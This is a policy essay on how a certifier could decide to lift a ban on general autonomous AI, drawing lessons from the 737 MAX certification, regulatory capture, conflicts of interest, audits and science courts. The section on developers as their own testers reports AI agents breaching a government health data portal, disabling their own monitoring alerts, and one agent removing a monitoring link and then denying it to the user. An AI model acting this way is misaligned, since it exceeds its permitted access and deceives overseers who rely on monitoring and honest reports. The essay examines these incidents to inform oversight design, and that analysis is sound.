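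The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing did not consistently update its safety assessments as MCAS grew more powerful. The documents Boeing gave the FAA never evaluated MCAS as a complete function, and they were so long and fragmented that reviewers struggled to tell whether MCAS complied. The FAA had delegated a high percentage of the findings to Boeing and knew too little about MCAS to judge the rest independently. Some engineers in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had limited experience with key parts of the plane. A draft of the pilots' manual described MCAS, but the final version did not, so the FAA board that decides what training pilots need was not fully aware of MCAS.

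The rules for updated designs also made the problem easier to miss. A manufacturer has to reassess only the parts it changes and the parts those changes affect. The inquiry concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule, but that the rule did not adequately address the combined effect of many small changes. An AI certifier would face the same difficulty if a developer presented each new model as a modest revision of one the certifier had already approved.

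### The crashes and the inquiries

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times after takeoff from Jakarta. The pilots lost control and all 189 people on board died. The same plane had malfunctioned in the same way the day before, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit realised that the crew could stop MCAS by cutting power to the stabiliser.

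The FAA told airlines how pilots should respond, but let the plane keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In December 2018, an FAA risk analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019, MCAS brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing all 157 people on board.

The two main inquiries agreed on much of what had gone wrong but differed over how much to blame delegation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international inquiry, held that even extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged, although it also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing staff who acted for the FAA. After an 18-month investigation that gathered about 600,000 pages of records, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient" and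 attributed this to regulatory capture. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The charge of partisanship does not apply to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which also found that the FAA had not understood MCAS well enough.

Both inquiries also rejected the idea that a plane is safe because it complies with the rules. Boeing and the FAA had suggested that the MAX was compliant. The committee replied that two crashes of a compliant plane in under five months showed that the rules were flawed. A developer could meet every written criterion for ending an AI ban and still have a dangerous system, if nobody had thought to write one for the way it fails.

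Better rules would not have been enough if the company misled the people applying them. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged one of them, and a jury acquitted him.

### Ending the grounding

China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, Europe followed a day later, and the United States grounded it on 13 March. The FAA's order had no end date, so the plane would stay on the ground until the agency acted. This made the grounding a ban that would have to end through certification. The FAA, which had approved the plane in 2017, would both certify it and decide whether to lift the ban.

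The FAA trusted Boeing much less this time. It took over issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX planes. It also convened an independent team of specialists to evaluate the redesigned MCAS, as the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes. When Boeing publicly predicted the plane would return by the end of 2019, the agency's new head, Steve Dickson, told the company its schedule was unrealistic.

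The FAA (2021) listed the faults that Boeing had to correct, including the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands. The new software compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once for each event, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the controls. Boeing also had to separate some wiring. FAA pilots flew the modified plane over three days in the summer of 2020, and the agency published its proposed requirements for public comment. Dickson, a former airline captain, flew the plane himself in September.

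The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. Airlines still had to install the changes, train their pilots in a simulator, and test-fly each stored plane before it carried passengers. A ban on an AI system could end the same way, with a general finding followed by a separate check on each installation.

Other regulators no longer accepted the FAA's findings without checking them. They had approved the MAX in 2017 largely on the basis of those findings, so their approvals had added little independent evidence that the plane was safe. This time Europe's aviation agency reviewed the flight controls more broadly, conducted its own flight tests, and did not allow the plane back until 27 January 2021. Unlike the FAA, it let pilots switch off a distracting stall alarm set off by a faulty sensor. It also temporarily barred the plane from some high-precision landings and got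 Boeing to agree to develop a third source of data on the plane's angle, calculated from other instruments. Canada also did its own tests and let pilots switch off the alarm.

China approved the modifications in December 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the plane until January 2023, more than two years after the American decision. Trade disputes with the United States may have contributed, so the delay is weak evidence that the Chinese regulator had found something the others missed. The European review is better evidence that a second certifier is worth having, because it took only ten weeks longer than the American one and the European regulator secured an improvement that the FAA had not required.

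### The 2020 law and the return of authority

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. The FAA must now approve each person a company selects to act on the agency's behalf, and managers who interfere with those people face fines. Unless the task is routine, the FAA also may not delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond. If that rule had applied to the MAX and Boeing had recognised MCAS as critical, the FAA would have had to examine the assumption that pilots would react within seconds.

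The law also barred the FAA from certifying any airliner after December 2022 unless it had a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. Two more versions of the MAX lacked such a system and were still uncertified at the deadline, so Congress removed the deadline for them. In exchange, it required the third source of angle data and a way to silence false stall alarms on every MAX, on a timetable that depended on when the FAA certified the MAX 10. The FAA did so in October 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). These measures, which European regulators had sought or allowed years earlier, will therefore become compulsory in the United States.

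Taking authority back from Boeing did not solve every problem. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that the panel had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts meant to hold it in place. Since 2019 only the FAA had been allowed to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX, so it had cleared this plane for delivery itself. Its inspectors were checking finished planes, and by then the cabin wall hid the fact that the bolts were missing. An independent certifier who inspects only the finished product can miss a fault that somebody watching the work would have seen.

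After that accident, the FAA limited MAX production to 38 planes a month. In September 2025 it began returning some of Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates, with company staff and government inspectors issuing them in alternate weeks. According to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026), the two groups made similar findings, and in July 2026 the agency returned the task to Boeing for all its MAX and 787 planes. By then it had raised the production limit to 47 MAX planes a month. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, said inspectors could now concentrate on finding defects earlier in manufacturing.

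Having company and government inspectors work alternate weeks is a cheap way to test whether the company's staff are as strict as the government's, and a body that certifies AI could do the same. But Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors, which gave them a strong reason to be careful. Two groups that make the same checks will also miss the same hidden faults. The trial covered only finished planes, so it is weak evidence on whether Boeing should make findings on a new design, the stage at which MCAS went wrong.

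### AI developers as their own testers

AI developers run most of the safety tests on their own models, usually without oversight from a regulator. They choose the tests, interpret the results and decide what to publish. Two of OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 illustrate the risks a certifier would take by relying on developers.

On 19 June, an agent that OpenAI was using internally to research medical spending broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 after recording it, by emailing an inbox meant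 for tip-offs from the public. Nobody noticed the email until the following afternoon.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records, and in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) it apologised for both the breach and its response. The first part of the delay is arguably more worrying than the second, because for almost two months the company apparently did not know what its system had done. A duty to report incidents promptly doesn't help with incidents the developer has not noticed. Australia now plans a regulator that could penalise companies for slow reporting or for refusing independent checks, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

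The second disclosure is that agents interfered with monitoring. In October, an agent disabled automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team, treating an earlier instruction not to send messages during a search as a reason to suppress them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that another agent removed a monitoring connection from a program it was moving, then told the user that it had not. OpenAI has no "satisfying explanation" yet. It did not count these incidents among its most severe, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

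AI agents now write and maintain much of the software that developers use to monitor them. An unsafe system could therefore switch off a warning, and honest employees who never saw the warning could certify the system as safe. The FAA did not have this problem with Boeing, because a plane cannot edit its own test records.

### The case for relying on developers

Developers can fairly reply that nobody else could do the work. They hold the models, the training data and the logs, and they employ many of the people who understand them. An outside tester may get only a few weeks with a nearly finished model. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach itself, and the public knows about its agents' interference with monitoring because the company published it. Developers might disclose fewer such incidents if the regulator were harsh.

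Access is easier to fix than skill, since a law can require developers to provide it. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. After Australia announced its plans, Prins Ralston, the head of the Australian Computer Society, asked where the people capable of testing the models would come from. The question seems fair, since the FAA office overseeing Boeing had the legal power to examine MCAS but too few specialists. Delegation may also worsen such a shortage, because engineers who only review other people's findings get little practice at making their own.

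### Which findings to delegate

A certifier could safely delegate findings that it can easily check. A developer's staff could certify how much computation a training run used, if tamper-resistant hardware kept a record. They could certify that the model in use is the exact one the certifier approved, which anyone with access to the files can confirm by comparing digital fingerprints. They could also run routine tests, provided the certifier chose them and repeated some without warning.

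Spot checks are good at catching general carelessness but are likely to miss a single mistake, even one that matters enormously. If 2% of a company's findings are wrong and the certifier rechecks 100 at random, it has about an 87% chance of catching at least one wrong finding. If only one of 1,000 findings is wrong, the same check will miss it 90% of the time. MCAS was one of many functions on the MAX, so the certifier has to pick out the findings that could lead to disaster and make those findings itself.

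For an AI system, the first of these is how much harm a failure could do, because that determines how much evidence the developer needs. The certifier should also test any claim that human supervisors would notice a problem and stop the system in time, since this claim resembles Boeing's assumption about pilots. It should decide whether a change to an approved model is small enough to skip a new review, because a change made partway through certification made MCAS dangerous. It would need its own evidence that the monitoring works, from logs that neither the developer's staff nor its agents can alter. The certifier should also decide whether an exit criterion has been met, even if developers supplied most of the data.

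## Conflicts of interest and capture of the certifier

Even a certifier that makes the critical findings itself can be influenced by people with a stake in the result. The House committee that investigated the 737 MAX blamed capture for much of what the FAA missed. A body that could certify the end of an AI ban would face pressure from companies for and against the ban, and its own staff would have jobs and reputations at stake.

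### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, because the state can do things for companies that they cannot do alone, such as keeping competitors out. People now closely associate his article with the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese describe in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, although he never used the phrase in it.

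Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter standard for claims of capture than Stigler did. Someone alleging capture must state in falsifiable terms what the public interest required. They must then show that policy moved away from it toward a special interest, and that the interest group intended this shift and caused an appreciable part of it.

Most accusations of capture fail to show intent and cause. Scholars often quote an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone, because it would come to see things the railroads' way as it got older. Carpenter and Moss point out that this was only a prediction. In another well-known case, large firms that had met US limits on cotton dust in factories stopped asking for changes, and the economist Kip Viscusi inferred that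 they wanted to keep newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss question this argument, since a rule can also last through inertia or because the public likes it.

An AI ban that continued after it was no longer needed would not prove that anyone had captured the certifier, even if some companies profited from it. A written exit criterion would make capture easier to prove, because it would record in advance what the public interest required. If the certifier refused a system that met every published test, critics could point to that refusal, but they would still need evidence of who had caused it.

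Capture can also weaken regulation or prevent it, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Governor Pritzker alleged something like this when he signed Illinois's AI law in July 2026, saying that Congress and the president had not passed a similar law because many of them were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this claim would also need proof. They add that capture comes in degrees, and that a partly captured regulator may still leave the public better off than no regulator would. If so, the remedy for a partly captured certifier is usually to repair it.

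### Companies that would gain from keeping the ban

A ban on general autonomous AI would leave tool AI legal, so companies that sell tools would have a reason to support keeping the ban. A firm whose software only reads medical scans would not have to compete with a system that could run the whole hospital. Large companies also handle regulatory paperwork better than small ones. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) gives the economist Sam Peltzman's examples of drug testing and the 2010 bank rules, which may have made people safer but were much harder on small firms.

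Commercial interests do best when they have moral allies. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle called this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after laws in the American South against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on religious grounds, and bootleggers benefited from a day without legal competitors. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the two groups never had to meet. With an AI ban, the Baptists would be people who sincerely fear the technology, including some religious leaders who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, and the bootleggers would be companies with tools to sell.

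Yandle's idea helps predict who will support a rule, but it doesn't show whether the rule is a good one, because a company can profit from a ban on something that really is dangerous. Critics of AI regulation often overlook this. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* accuses Dario Amodei of spreading fears that "conveniently crush his competition". Whatever his motives, Anthropic would be an odd bootlegger for a full ban, because it builds the kind of system the ban would cover. The accusation fits expensive licensing better, since a large developer could afford it and a small one could not.

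### The antitrust suit over a slowdown

In a pending lawsuit filed in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini allege that OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust law by agreeing to slow AI development, which reduced the value of their subscriptions. They sued on behalf of a proposed class of subscribers. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs say most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for a joint slowdown and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with him. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) adds that the plaintiffs trace the coordination back to the statement that AI company employees signed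 in July.

The companies did not immediately comment on the suit. In his essay, Amodei had acknowledged the antitrust problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover certain safety conversations. Altman had said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin the work. No court has ruled on whether the four men's public statements amount to an agreement.

The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. American courts generally protect joint lobbying, even for rules that would hurt competitors. Antitrust law would therefore do little to stop tool-AI companies from campaigning together to keep a ban, so the certifier would need its own protections.

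### Officials and safety organisations

The certifier might also keep the ban to serve its own interests. A ban would give money, authority and prestige to the agency that ran it, the institutes that advised the agency and the firms that tested systems for it, and many of them would shrink or close when the ban ended. Carpenter and Moss focus on capture by industry but accept that other groups, including activists who value safety more than the public does, can capture a regulator.

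Few of these people would need to be cynical. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines* cites a report that concluded that medical researchers who had staked their careers on a theory were likely to resist evidence that their whole field was mistaken. A scientist who had spent twenty years warning that nobody could control general autonomous AI might also find it hard to accept evidence that it could be controlled, and would have honest reasons to ask for one more test.

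Officials also get more blame for wrongly approving something than for wrongly rejecting it. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, complained that he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings about drugs it had approved were too frequent to count.

By the earlier formula, a certifier should approve a system at 90% confidence if a wrongful lift would do nine times as much harm as a correct one would do good. People who agreed completely about the evidence could still require different levels of confidence because of their incentives. An official who expected all the blame for the harm, but credit for only a tenth of the good, would require about 99% (9 / 9.1). An expert paid by a builder, who felt only a tenth of the harm, would require about 47% (0.9 / 1.9).

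The FDA became quicker after people with AIDS protested outside its headquarters in 1988 to demand access to experimental drugs. The protesters knew they were ill and what they wanted. People who will need a cure that general autonomous AI might discover in ten years cannot organise in the same way, so most of the pressure to lift an AI ban would come from the companies that hoped to build it.

### Builders who would pay to have the ban lifted

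AI companies have plenty of money. Investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have put more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports safeguards. Winning over experts would cost far less than winning elections. A builder could offer them consulting work, research grants, or access to models and computing power that university scientists cannot afford.

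The FDA's 2021 approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug its advisers had declined to support, shows how close a regulator and an applicant can become without bribery. Investigators for two House committees later counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the agency and the manufacturer, Biogen, in the year from July 2019. The two also wrote a joint briefing document for the advisers, although one of the agency's statisticians thought the evidence was too weak. The committees called the relationship atypical. The FDA replied that its decision was based on science and that talking often to companies was part of its job.

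By Carpenter and Moss's standard, capture is suspected in this case but not proven. Biogen clearly tried to influence the decision, but FDA officials may have sincerely believed that patients with a fatal disease and few treatments should have the choice. Carpenter and Moss use the term cultural capture when officials come to share an industry's way of thinking, but they would apply it here only if Biogen had deliberately caused that change and the public had been harmed.

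The FDA usually follows its advisers. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, which covers 2010 to 2021, found that when they disagreed, the agency was more likely to favour approval. It rarely reconvened the advisers before approving a drug they had voted against. The fear that officials will be overcautious therefore does not fit the FDA's recent record well.

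### How ties affect votes

Studies of FDA advisory committees provide some of the best measurements of how financial ties affect votes. Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one adviser disclosed a conflict of interest at 73% of the meetings, but only 1% of advisers recused themselves. The link between ties and votes was weak, and excluding every adviser with a conflict would not have changed the result at any meeting they analysed.

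Genevieve Pham-Kanter found a clearer effect in 2014, using data from 1997 to 2011. Advisers without ties voted for the applicant's drug about 52% of the time, and advisers with ties only to the applicant did so about 63% of the time. Those who had served on an advisory board for the applicant alone voted for its drug 84% of the time. Advisers with ties to both the applicant and its competitors showed no such bias. These are correlations, and a company may hire experts who already like its drugs.

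The result for competitors might not carry over to AI. A drug company usually loses when a rival's drug succeeds, so an expert's ties to both may cancel out. If one AI builder persuaded a certifier to end the ban, every other builder would benefit too, so consulting for more builders would give an expert more reason to vote yes.

Even a few biased members can matter a great deal, depending on which way they lean. Suppose that three members of the earlier panel of 15, under the 12-vote rule, always vote "safe" while the others judge as before. An unsafe system's chance of approval rises from 0.009% to about 0.17%, which is still small. If the three always vote against lifting the ban instead, the effect is the same as three absences, and a safe system's chance of approval is only about 7%. A high threshold therefore protects well against builders who capture a few members, but it allows anyone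 who wants to keep the ban to usually block approval of a safe system by capturing just as few.

### Disclosure, recusal and shareholdings

The easiest rule to adopt is to make experts disclose their interests. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, after an outside review criticised it for having none. Authors must declare jobs, investments, consulting work and other interests that could significantly impair their objectivity. The policy does not treat a strong opinion as a conflict if the person has nothing to gain from it. The IPCC instead seeks a mix of views among its authors. An AI certifier would need the same distinction between opinions and interests, because almost everyone qualified to serve already has an opinion about the danger.

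Disclosing a conflict of interest is weak protection on its own. *Conflict of interest disclosure in biomedical research* reviews studies in which researchers with financial ties were more likely to reach favourable conclusions, and warns that disclosed conflicts, like hidden ones, can do harm. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more if the estimates were high. The advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough to offset the exaggeration.

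Recusal, in which a member with a conflict sits out a decision, is stronger, but regulators often waive it. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* (2006) reports that the FDA at the time granted waivers when the interest was too small to affect the adviser's integrity or when the agency's need for the adviser outweighed the conflict. The second ground is risky for AI, because a certifier could use it to waive recusal for nearly any leading expert.

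A ban on shareholding is easier to enforce. It would have to cover unvested shares and options, since many AI researchers hold a large part of their wealth in their employers. It should also cover shares in tool-AI companies, which might lose value if the ban on general autonomous AI ended. Some experts would refuse to sell, but the government can reduce the cost of selling. American officials who must sell assets to avoid a conflict of interest can already defer the tax on their gains.

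### Who hires and pays the evaluator

Enron, an energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work, so an honest audit put more than half of that income at risk. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. It also required the partner in charge of each audit to step down after five years, and moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of outside directors. It created a board to inspect auditors, funded by compulsory fees on listed companies, but each company still pays its own auditor.

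Illinois's new AI law has the same weakness. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it makes Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, payment may not depend on the result, and the auditor must list its staff's conflicts of interest in its report.

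The audit clause does not require developers to change auditors after a set number of years, or make auditors wait before taking a job with a developer they have audited. It does not expressly forbid an auditor from selling other services to the same developer, though a court might read the ban on financial interests that way. An auditor could therefore keep a valuable client by being lenient, even if the audit fee is fixed. The audit covers whether the developer has complied with the law, including its own published safety plan, which is a much narrower question than whether a system is safe enough to exempt from a ban.

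An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more accurate. Factories there had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as legal. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this for about half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment.

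An AI certifier could easily adopt a central fund to pay evaluators. Illinois already plans to charge large developers for the cost of administering its law, and a similar charge could finance the fund. Random assignment of evaluators to developers would be harder to make effective, because it does little good if only three or four organisations can evaluate the most capable systems and all of them hope to work for the developers later. The certifier could at least assign individual testers at random from a shared pool.

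The certifier would have its own interest in keeping the ban, because its staff could lose their jobs if the ban ended. Pooling money from developers would not remove that interest. A legislature could reduce it by guaranteeing the certifier's budget for several years after the ban ended and giving its staff the job of monitoring the newly legal systems.

### Waiting periods, fixed terms and balanced panels

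A regulator may go easy on a company that might hire them later. Carpenter and Moss mention a US communications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in several decisions that favoured industry and soon afterwards left for a senior job at a regulated company. They call capture plausible in such a case but stress that it is not proven. A required waiting period before such a move addresses the suspicion without requiring proof. The law passed after Enron applies a similar rule to auditors. If a member of the audit team takes a top finance job with the client, the audit firm generally cannot audit that client for a year.

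For decisions about AI, one year is a short waiting period between leaving the certifier and joining a developer, because a developer could promise an expert a job worth millions and wait. A longer period would deter more recruits unless the certifier paid them for the time they could not work. Waiting periods before joining the certifier also matter, and both kinds should cover jobs at safety groups that campaign for the AI ban as well as jobs at developers.

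Fixed terms protect members from dismissal over an unpopular finding, although Trump's removal of a nuclear commissioner shows that this protection depends on enforcement. Limiting members to a single term also frees them from having to please whoever would decide on their reappointment.

A balanced panel is meant to offset interests that nobody can eliminate. The board that inspects American auditors, for example, has five members, and exactly two of them must be or have been certified accountants. But balance is easy to fake with members who are supposed to speak for the public. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 FDA committee meetings at which advisers voted between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from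 drug companies. At 11%, the group had received money from the company whose drug was under review, and representatives often did not disclose their link with the group at the meeting.

Kanter and Mankowitz did not measure whether these ties changed any votes. They may well have missed some ties, since they counted only donors they could find in public records. A builder could create similar ties by funding patients' groups that hoped for AI-designed cures, and a tool-AI company could fund a union or a safety charity. Rules that covered only direct payments to panel members would not cover either kind of funding.

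### Too few experts without ties

All these rules assume that enough qualified people remain after the certifier excludes everyone with a conflict. AI has few such people, because most of those who have trained the largest models have worked for a handful of companies, and many independent safety researchers rely on a few donors. One person can have both kinds of tie. Jaan Tallinn, for example, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the ban, and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

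Excluding everyone with ties would also exclude knowledge that the certifier needs. In exceptional cases, the climate panel can keep an author who has a conflict of interest but makes a unique contribution, if it can manage the conflict and publicly explains its decision.

A better model for a certifier is the World Health Organization's cancer agency. When it assesses whether a substance causes cancer, it can invite specialists who have a conflict of interest if their knowledge is essential. They may answer questions, but they may not draft the assessment or take part in the final judgement. An AI certifier could consult developers' engineers and ban campaigners on the same terms, and reserve the votes for statisticians, security specialists and safety engineers from other industries. The voting members would need to understand AI well enough to notice a misleading answer, so the certifier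 would have to recruit and train them years before the first application arrived.

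## Science courts and adversarial hearings

A certifier that questions developers' engineers and ban campaigners still has to decide whom to believe. In 1967 the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a procedure for such disputes, which journalists later called a science court. Experts would argue openly for their positions, and scientists with no stake in the result would judge only the facts.

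### Kantrowitz's design

Kantrowitz was concerned with decisions that mix new science with moral or political choices and cannot wait for scientists to agree. Governments usually consulted advisory committees about these decisions, but he thought committee members often arrived with their minds made up and did not answer to the public. He wanted to separate the scientific questions from the moral and political ones, have some people argue the scientific questions and others judge them, and publish the findings (Jurs 2010, *Science Court*).

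In 1975 Kantrowitz added cross-examination. The next year he chaired a task force for President Gerald Ford's administration, which worked out a procedure.

1. The court invites interested groups to bid for the job of advocate, much as an agency chooses contractors.
2. Each advocate files statements of fact, and the judges remove any that express a preference about policy.
3. Each side accepts or challenges the other's statements. Those that both accept go straight into the final report.
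4. The advocates cross-examine each other on the rest, in front of scientists from neighbouring fields who can follow the argument but have taken no side in it.
5. The judges publish the agreed facts, their findings on the contested ones, and a list of questions that nobody can yet answer. They make no recommendation about policy.

### Why it never got a full trial

About 250 people discussed the plan at a meeting in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976, and by January 1977, leaders of 28 scientific organisations had endorsed a trial of it. Then Jimmy Carter replaced Ford, and the new administration had other priorities. Kantrowitz thought politicians and their scientific advisers did not want an institution they might not be able to control.

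In 1977 the governor of Minnesota suggested a science court to settle a dispute over a high-voltage power line, but the two sides never agreed to take part. Critics said the idea had failed. Kantrowitz replied, correctly, that nobody had tried it, but a procedure that needs both sides' consent is not much use if one of them usually refuses.

Allan Mazur, a sociologist who drafted much of the task force's report with Kantrowitz, found the same problem in small trials at universities. In *The Science Court* (Mazur, 1993), he recalls that the side losing the political fight always wanted a hearing, while the side winning it had to be pushed to take part. If an AI ban continued by default, developers would want a hearing and supporters of the ban would have a reason to stay away. If the ban were about to expire, the incentives would reverse. The law would therefore have to let the court appoint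 an advocate for a side that refused to attend.

### Can a court separate facts from values?

Critics doubted that anyone could separate the facts from the policy. *Science Courts, Evidentiary Procedures and Mixed Science-Policy Decisions* (Cranor, 1993) gives the example of tests for whether a chemical causes cancer. By convention, scientists call a result significant only if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers, so choosing a threshold partly means deciding which mistake is worse.

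The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose a system breaks a rule in 15 of 1,000 trials with no sign of monitoring, and in 5 of 1,000 trials with clear signs of it. If monitoring made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear about 4% of the time. A judge using a 5% threshold would report a difference and a judge using a 1% threshold would not, even though they agreed on the counts. The judges could avoid this by publishing the counts and the 4% figure and letting the deciding authority choose the threshold. Cranor warns that a report without any policy judgements may be almost unintelligible to non-experts, but this one would take only a few sentences to explain.

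Kantrowitz answered that scientists have no special standing on moral questions, so the more a decision mixes science with morals, the more the public needs to know which part is which. Mazur adds that he never had serious trouble separating them in practice. In a dispute over whether power lines harm health, two scientists who thought the lines were harmful gave him a list of factual claims. Their opponents called the claims vague and untestable, and the two scientists then wrote a clearer list. The two sides had testified at the same hearings but had never discussed their disagreements directly.

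The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues in Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022) that people can't debate science apart from its use, and she considers Kantrowitz's version of the science court elitist. She would have a jury of ordinary citizens hear the experts. Such a jury would be well suited to deciding how much risk from AI is acceptable, but less suited to deciding whether a test of an AI system was sound.

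### Does advocacy reward winning?

Another objection is that advocates try to win, so they may hide weak points and exaggerate strong ones. Kantrowitz accepted that advocates are not objective, which is why he wanted someone else to judge. He also thought cross-examination would expose weaknesses that a committee might politely ignore. Cross-examination works only if both sides have similar resources and access. An AI developer would have the model, the logs and hundreds of engineers, so the court would have to give the opposing advocate a budget and the right to run tests.

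Critics also pointed out that anyone competent to judge a technical dispute has probably already formed an opinion on it. Kantrowitz proposed choosing judges from neighbouring fields. For AI, these fields might include statistics, computer security and accident investigation.

Some critics feared that an official verdict would silence dissenting scientists, and compared the court to the Church's treatment of Galileo. Publishing the reasoning would make a verdict easier to challenge, but Mazur eventually decided to do without judges. In his trials, nobody could have settled the few claims still in dispute at the end without more data. He proposed that a referee instead help the two sides list what they agree and disagree about. That would be cheaper, but an AI certifier would probably still need judges, because an advocate with billions of dollars at stake could refuse to concede a point that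 the evidence had settled.

### The aspartame board

The nearest thing to a real science court was a public board of inquiry on the artificial sweetener aspartame, which met in 1980. The FDA had approved aspartame in 1974. John Olney, a psychiatrist who studied how amino acids can damage the brain, and James Turner, a consumer lawyer, objected. They gave up their right to a formal hearing on condition that the FDA set up the board, made up of three scientists from outside the agency. The board had to wait while auditors spent more than two years checking studies by the manufacturer, G. D. Searle. The auditors concluded that the studies were authentic.

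Under the FDA's rules, which are still in force, the commissioner chooses one board member from each side's nominees and a chairman, who need not be a nominee. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Public Hearing Before a Public Board of Inquiry* (1979) describes the proceedings as "a scientific inquiry rather than a legal trial". Participants may not interrupt one another and need the chairman's permission to ask questions, so there is much less cross-examination than Kantrowitz wanted.

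The FDA asked the board whether aspartame might cause brain damage, whether it might cause brain tumours in rats, and whether the agency should allow it. Kantrowitz would have left the last question to the agency. The board heard three days of testimony and gave its decision eight months later, on 1 October 1980. It found no added risk of brain damage, but thought the evidence suggested that aspartame might cause tumours. It withdrew the approval pending more animal tests.

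A new commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, reversed the board's finding on tumours in July 1981 and approved aspartame. The dispute was mainly about how often untreated rats of this strain get brain tumours. The board had relied on published rates below 1%, which made the rates in Searle's studies look high. Hayes's decision, the FDA's *Aspartame* (1981), cited other data, including a National Cancer Institute programme in which 8 of 368 untreated rats (2.2%) had tumours. In Searle's studies, 7 of 356 untreated rats (2.0%) did. If about 2% was normal, the right comparison was between treated and untreated rats in the same study, and Hayes found no effect there. One study had seemed to find more tumours at higher doses, but he thought this depended largely on a single unusual tumour.

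Hayes's advisers were divided. According to UPI (1987), a statistician, Satya Dubey, had called the tumour data "worrisome", and two other statisticians agreed with him that Searle had not proved aspartame safe. Congress's auditors, the GAO, reported in *Food Additive Approval Process Followed for Aspartame* (1987) that three of the five advisers who reviewed the tumour question were unconvinced. The GAO found no evidence that anyone had put pressure on Hayes, and did not try to judge the science.

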